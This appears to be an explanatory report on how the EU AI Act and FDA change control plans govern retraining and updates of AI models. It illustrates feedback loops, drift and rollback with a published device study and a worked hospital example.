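When monitoring shows that a system has become less accurate, providers usually retrain it on newer data. But retraining produces a model that nobody has assessed, and if the old model influenced the newer data, the new one may learn from the distortion. Leaving the old model unchanged keeps its approval valid while its accuracy continues to fall. If regulators require a full review of every update, providers have a reason to keep using old models. Without any required review, a provider can get one model approved and then replace it with an untested one.

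Under similar compromises in the EU and the US, a provider can describe future updates in advance, along with the tests they must pass, and then release updates that fit the description without a new review.

### Substantial modification in the EU

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. Under Article 43(4), the provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with its current deployer. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An unplanned bug fix that affects neither compliance nor intended purpose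 needs no new assessment.

Article 43(4) adds that when a system continues to learn after release, changes to it and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Lawyers can dispute whether a system retrained in batches "continues to learn", but the answer matters less here than for feedback loops, because Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes to any system from the definition of substantial modification.

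The protection a new assessment offers depends on who carries it out. For most listed uses, including credit scoring and hiring, the provider assesses its own system. A lender that substantially modifies its credit model must document that the new model complies, but no outside body checks this before release. For medical devices, the assessment follows medical device law and includes the AI Act's requirements.

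Drift changes the data, not the system, so a fixed model never needs a new assessment under Article 43(4), however inaccurate it becomes. The duties on accuracy and monitoring still apply. If an outside body has issued a certificate under the Act, Article 44 limits it to five years for regulated products and four for listed uses, and requires a re-assessment to extend it.

### When an updated system is still the same system

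Recital 128 of the Act treats a substantially modified system as a new one. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, asks how to tell when this has happened. In one of his cases, an emergency department uses a system that sorts patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease among older people, the provider retrains the model through overnight updates over about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists the system is the same. Many clinicians disagree and want a full re-assessment.

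The Act does not clearly settle the dispute. Recital 128 covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new software architecture, but Article 3(23) requires that the change actually affect compliance. Stable accuracy is not enough to show that compliance is unaffected, because the Act has other requirements.

Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same as long as its function, the requirements it must meet to count as working properly, and how well it meets them overall stay the same. He suggests dividing overall performance into a few bands, so that small fluctuations don't count as changes. In the triage case, the fairness constraints and explanations change the requirements, and the retraining probably reflects a fall in performance. Unless the provider planned for these changes, the hospital has a new system.

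This approach deals with drift better than the Act's definition does. Even an unaltered model would count as a different system once its performance fell into a lower band, and Ferrario would then consider a re-assessment. But a single overall score can hide a serious decline. If accuracy and fairness count equally, a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 and a rise in fairness from 80 to 90 leave the score at 85, although the system makes twice as many errors. Ferrario accepts that the weights depend on the context and the designer, and wants providers to declare and justify them.

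He also considers it "practically untenable" to anticipate every permissible change, and warns that vague rules may encourage providers to avoid re-assessment. For example, a plan that allowed "retraining as needed to maintain performance" would permit almost any change.

### Predetermined change control plans in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, and generally requires a new authorisation before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. This section lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the manufacturer then needs no new submission for any change that follows the plan.

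FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The guidance, which FDA reissued in August 2025, is not binding, but it recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often the manufacturer expects to make them, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
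- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes acceptance criteria and any triggers for retraining, such as observed drift or a certain amount of new data.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The protocol should state that the manufacturer will not release an update that fails its test. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. The manufacturer should also compare each new version with both the latest version and the original. If each update is allowed to be three percentage points less accurate than the last, five updates could lose 15 points without any of them failing. Applying the same limit to the comparison with the original keeps the total loss to three points.

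FDA gives the example of software that warns of instability in intensive-care patients. The manufacturer retrains it to reduce false alarms and needs no new submission, because its plan allows this change if the model still catches nearly as many true cases. But if the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this, because the plan contains no test for such predictions.

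Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. However, a manufacturer that never makes the planned changes has not departed from the plan. The plan therefore makes retraining easier but doesn't require it, even when the model is deteriorating.

The guidance also puts little pressure on manufacturers to plan for rollback, which means restoring an earlier version after a bad update. It mentions rollback only in a list of example questions, one of which is whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for it, "if applicable".

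According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 machine learning-enabled medical devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (17%) had a change control plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. These figures don't include the number of updates that manufacturers made under the plans.

### An update tested on old patients

Fibresolve, software from the company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study with authors from IMVARIA, describes the second version, which adds another neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When any of these is missing,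 the software uses the first version instead.

The plan required the new version to meet the original accuracy targets and to be less than 10 percentage points worse than the first version. The researchers tested both on the same 300 patients. The new version found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the first version, and wrongly flagged 26 of the other 217, compared with 29. It passed, although the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The margin was generous, since a 10-point loss would mean missing about eight of the 34 patients the first version found.

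The company had also validated the first version on these patients, whose records came from a collection that ended in 2018. The test therefore shows that the update did no harm on those patients, but not how well either version works on patients in 2026. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not an independent validation.

Reusing a test set can also make a model look better than it is. If a manufacturer tries ten equally good models on the same 83 cases and keeps the one with the highest score, luck alone can inflate that score by several points. FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent developers from learning too much about reused test data. The problem is less serious for Fibresolve, which had a single planned change, than for a model updated every month.

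### FDA's work on performance in use

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), FDA acknowledged that the usual tests on past data "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked manufacturers, hospitals and others how they measure the performance of AI devices in use, what triggers a closer evaluation and how they respond when performance declines. It also asked which methods work best for incorporating clinical outcomes into model updates, a step that can introduce a feedback loop. Comments were due by 1 December 2025.

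Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that most of the FDA's earlier guidance on real-world evidence concerned one-time studies, whereas the request emphasised continuous monitoring. *From Bench to Bedside* describes 2025 draft guidance that discusses plans for detecting drift after release.

The request proposed no policy, and the follow-up in 2026 has been modest. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, FDA's priorities for the year included final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general. They also included new frameworks for evaluating performance in use, which the law firm described as "yet to come".

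### A hospital model retrained every year

Take the earlier example of a hospital model that predicts sudden deterioration. With its alerts on, early treatment cuts the deterioration rate among high-risk patients from 40% to 10%, and the number among all patients falls from 60 to 30 in 1,000. The model learned the higher rates before the hospital turned on its alerts, and it flags anyone with a risk of at least 20%. The provider has the following plan for updates:

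| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain once a year on the latest year's records, with the same inputs, patients and purpose |
| Test set | 10,000 patients from that year, kept out of training |
| Acceptance threshold | AUC at most 0.02 below the current version's, and predicted deteriorations within 15% of the actual number |
| Rollback | Restore the previous version if more than 45 in 1,000 patients deteriorate in any quarter |

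In the EU, the provider would put this plan in its technical documentation for the initial assessment. In the US, it would submit the plan to FDA with the device. The two systems then treat its later choices in much the same way:

| What the provider does | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Releases an update that passed | No new assessment | No new submission |
| Releases an update that failed | New assessment if the change affects compliance | Probably needs a new submission first |
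| Extends the model to children | New assessment, because the purpose changes | New submission, because the plan doesn't cover it |
| Doesn't retrain | No new assessment, but accuracy and monitoring duties apply | No new submission and no departure from the plan |

In the first year, an error removes a third of the deteriorations from the training records but not from the test set. The retrained model predicts about 200 deteriorations among the 10,000 test patients, but 300 occurred, so the provider can't release it. An AUC test alone might have missed the fault, because AUC measures only how the model ranks patients.

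The provider corrects the error and retrains. On the test set, the new model correctly predicts 300 deteriorations, while the current version predicts 600. Both rank patients equally well. The update looks much better only because doctors treated the patients whom the current version flagged, which lowered the number of deteriorations to 300. As in the earlier example, the new model puts high-risk patients below the alert threshold, the alerts stop, and deteriorations return to 60 in 1,000.

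Comparing the update with the original model wouldn't prevent this, since the original also predicts 600. A fixed minimum AUC wouldn't be a good solution either. In this example, treatment lowers the AUC of both models from 0.80 to 0.62, so a minimum of 0.75 would block the harmful update but also nearly every good one.

The rollback rule works, but only after some patients have been harmed. If the hospital has 2,500 patients a quarter, about 150 deteriorate instead of 75. That is above the limit of 112, so the provider restores the old model, but by then about 75 patients have deteriorated whom the alerts would have protected. The rule has to be based on patients' outcomes rather than prediction errors, because the restored model predicts 150 deteriorations a quarter while treatment keeps the number at 75. A rule based on errors would soon lead the provider to withdraw that model too. Even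 a rule based on outcomes can trigger an unnecessary rollback, because a bad winter could push the number above the limit when the model is sound.

Testing the retrained model on patients from before the alerts could stop the update before release. Of those patients, 60 in 1,000 deteriorated, twice as many as the new model predicts, so it would fail. But an old test set can also block a good update. If deteriorations had fallen because all high-risk patients now receive a new drug, whether or not the model flags them, the retrained model's lower estimates would be correct.

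| Test patients | If treatment after alerts caused the fall | If the new drug caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Latest year, alerts on | Passes | Passes |
| Before the alerts | Fails | Fails |
| Latest year, at a hospital where the model runs silently | Fails | Passes |
| Right decision | Reject | Release |

Only testing on the silent hospital's records gives the right answer in both cases, because those records are recent and the alerts haven't affected them. Neither the EU nor the US specifically requires such a test. Article 10(2)(f) of the AI Act should at least lead the provider to examine the new records for bias that could affect patients' health. The FDA's example questions cover bias in new training and test data in general terms, but none mentions outcomes that the device itself has changed.

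### Freedom to update or new evidence

Supporters of change control plans say delay also harms patients. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that a one-time approval assumes a system will stay the same, which doesn't suit models that learn from new data. In *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a surgeons' society warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say updates could previously take years to reach clinics, and that a comparison on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than a new clinical study for each revision.

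New evidence can be slow to arrive. In Fibresolve's test group, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days. If diagnoses took as long in a new group, a manufacturer that had to wait for them before every update would make few updates.

Critics reply that old evidence can't show whether an update works for current patients. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* proposes formal tests after release, and would limit their cost by finding the subgroups that a change has affected and collecting new labels mainly from them. This could make new evidence affordable for many updates, but the problem of identifying those subgroups is still unsolved. Targeted labels also don't help if the model's own alerts have changed the outcomes.

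The case for new evidence is therefore strongest when a model's outputs can change the labels in its next test. The deterioration model needs to be tested on recent patients whose care it didn't influence. An old, fixed test set is more defensible for Fibresolve, since 95% of the patients in it had a tissue sample supporting the diagnosis. If doctors come to trust the software and order fewer biopsies, new records will contain fewer independent diagnoses. The old test set will then be the more reliable check on the software's effect on its own data, but it will become less representative of current patients and scanners.
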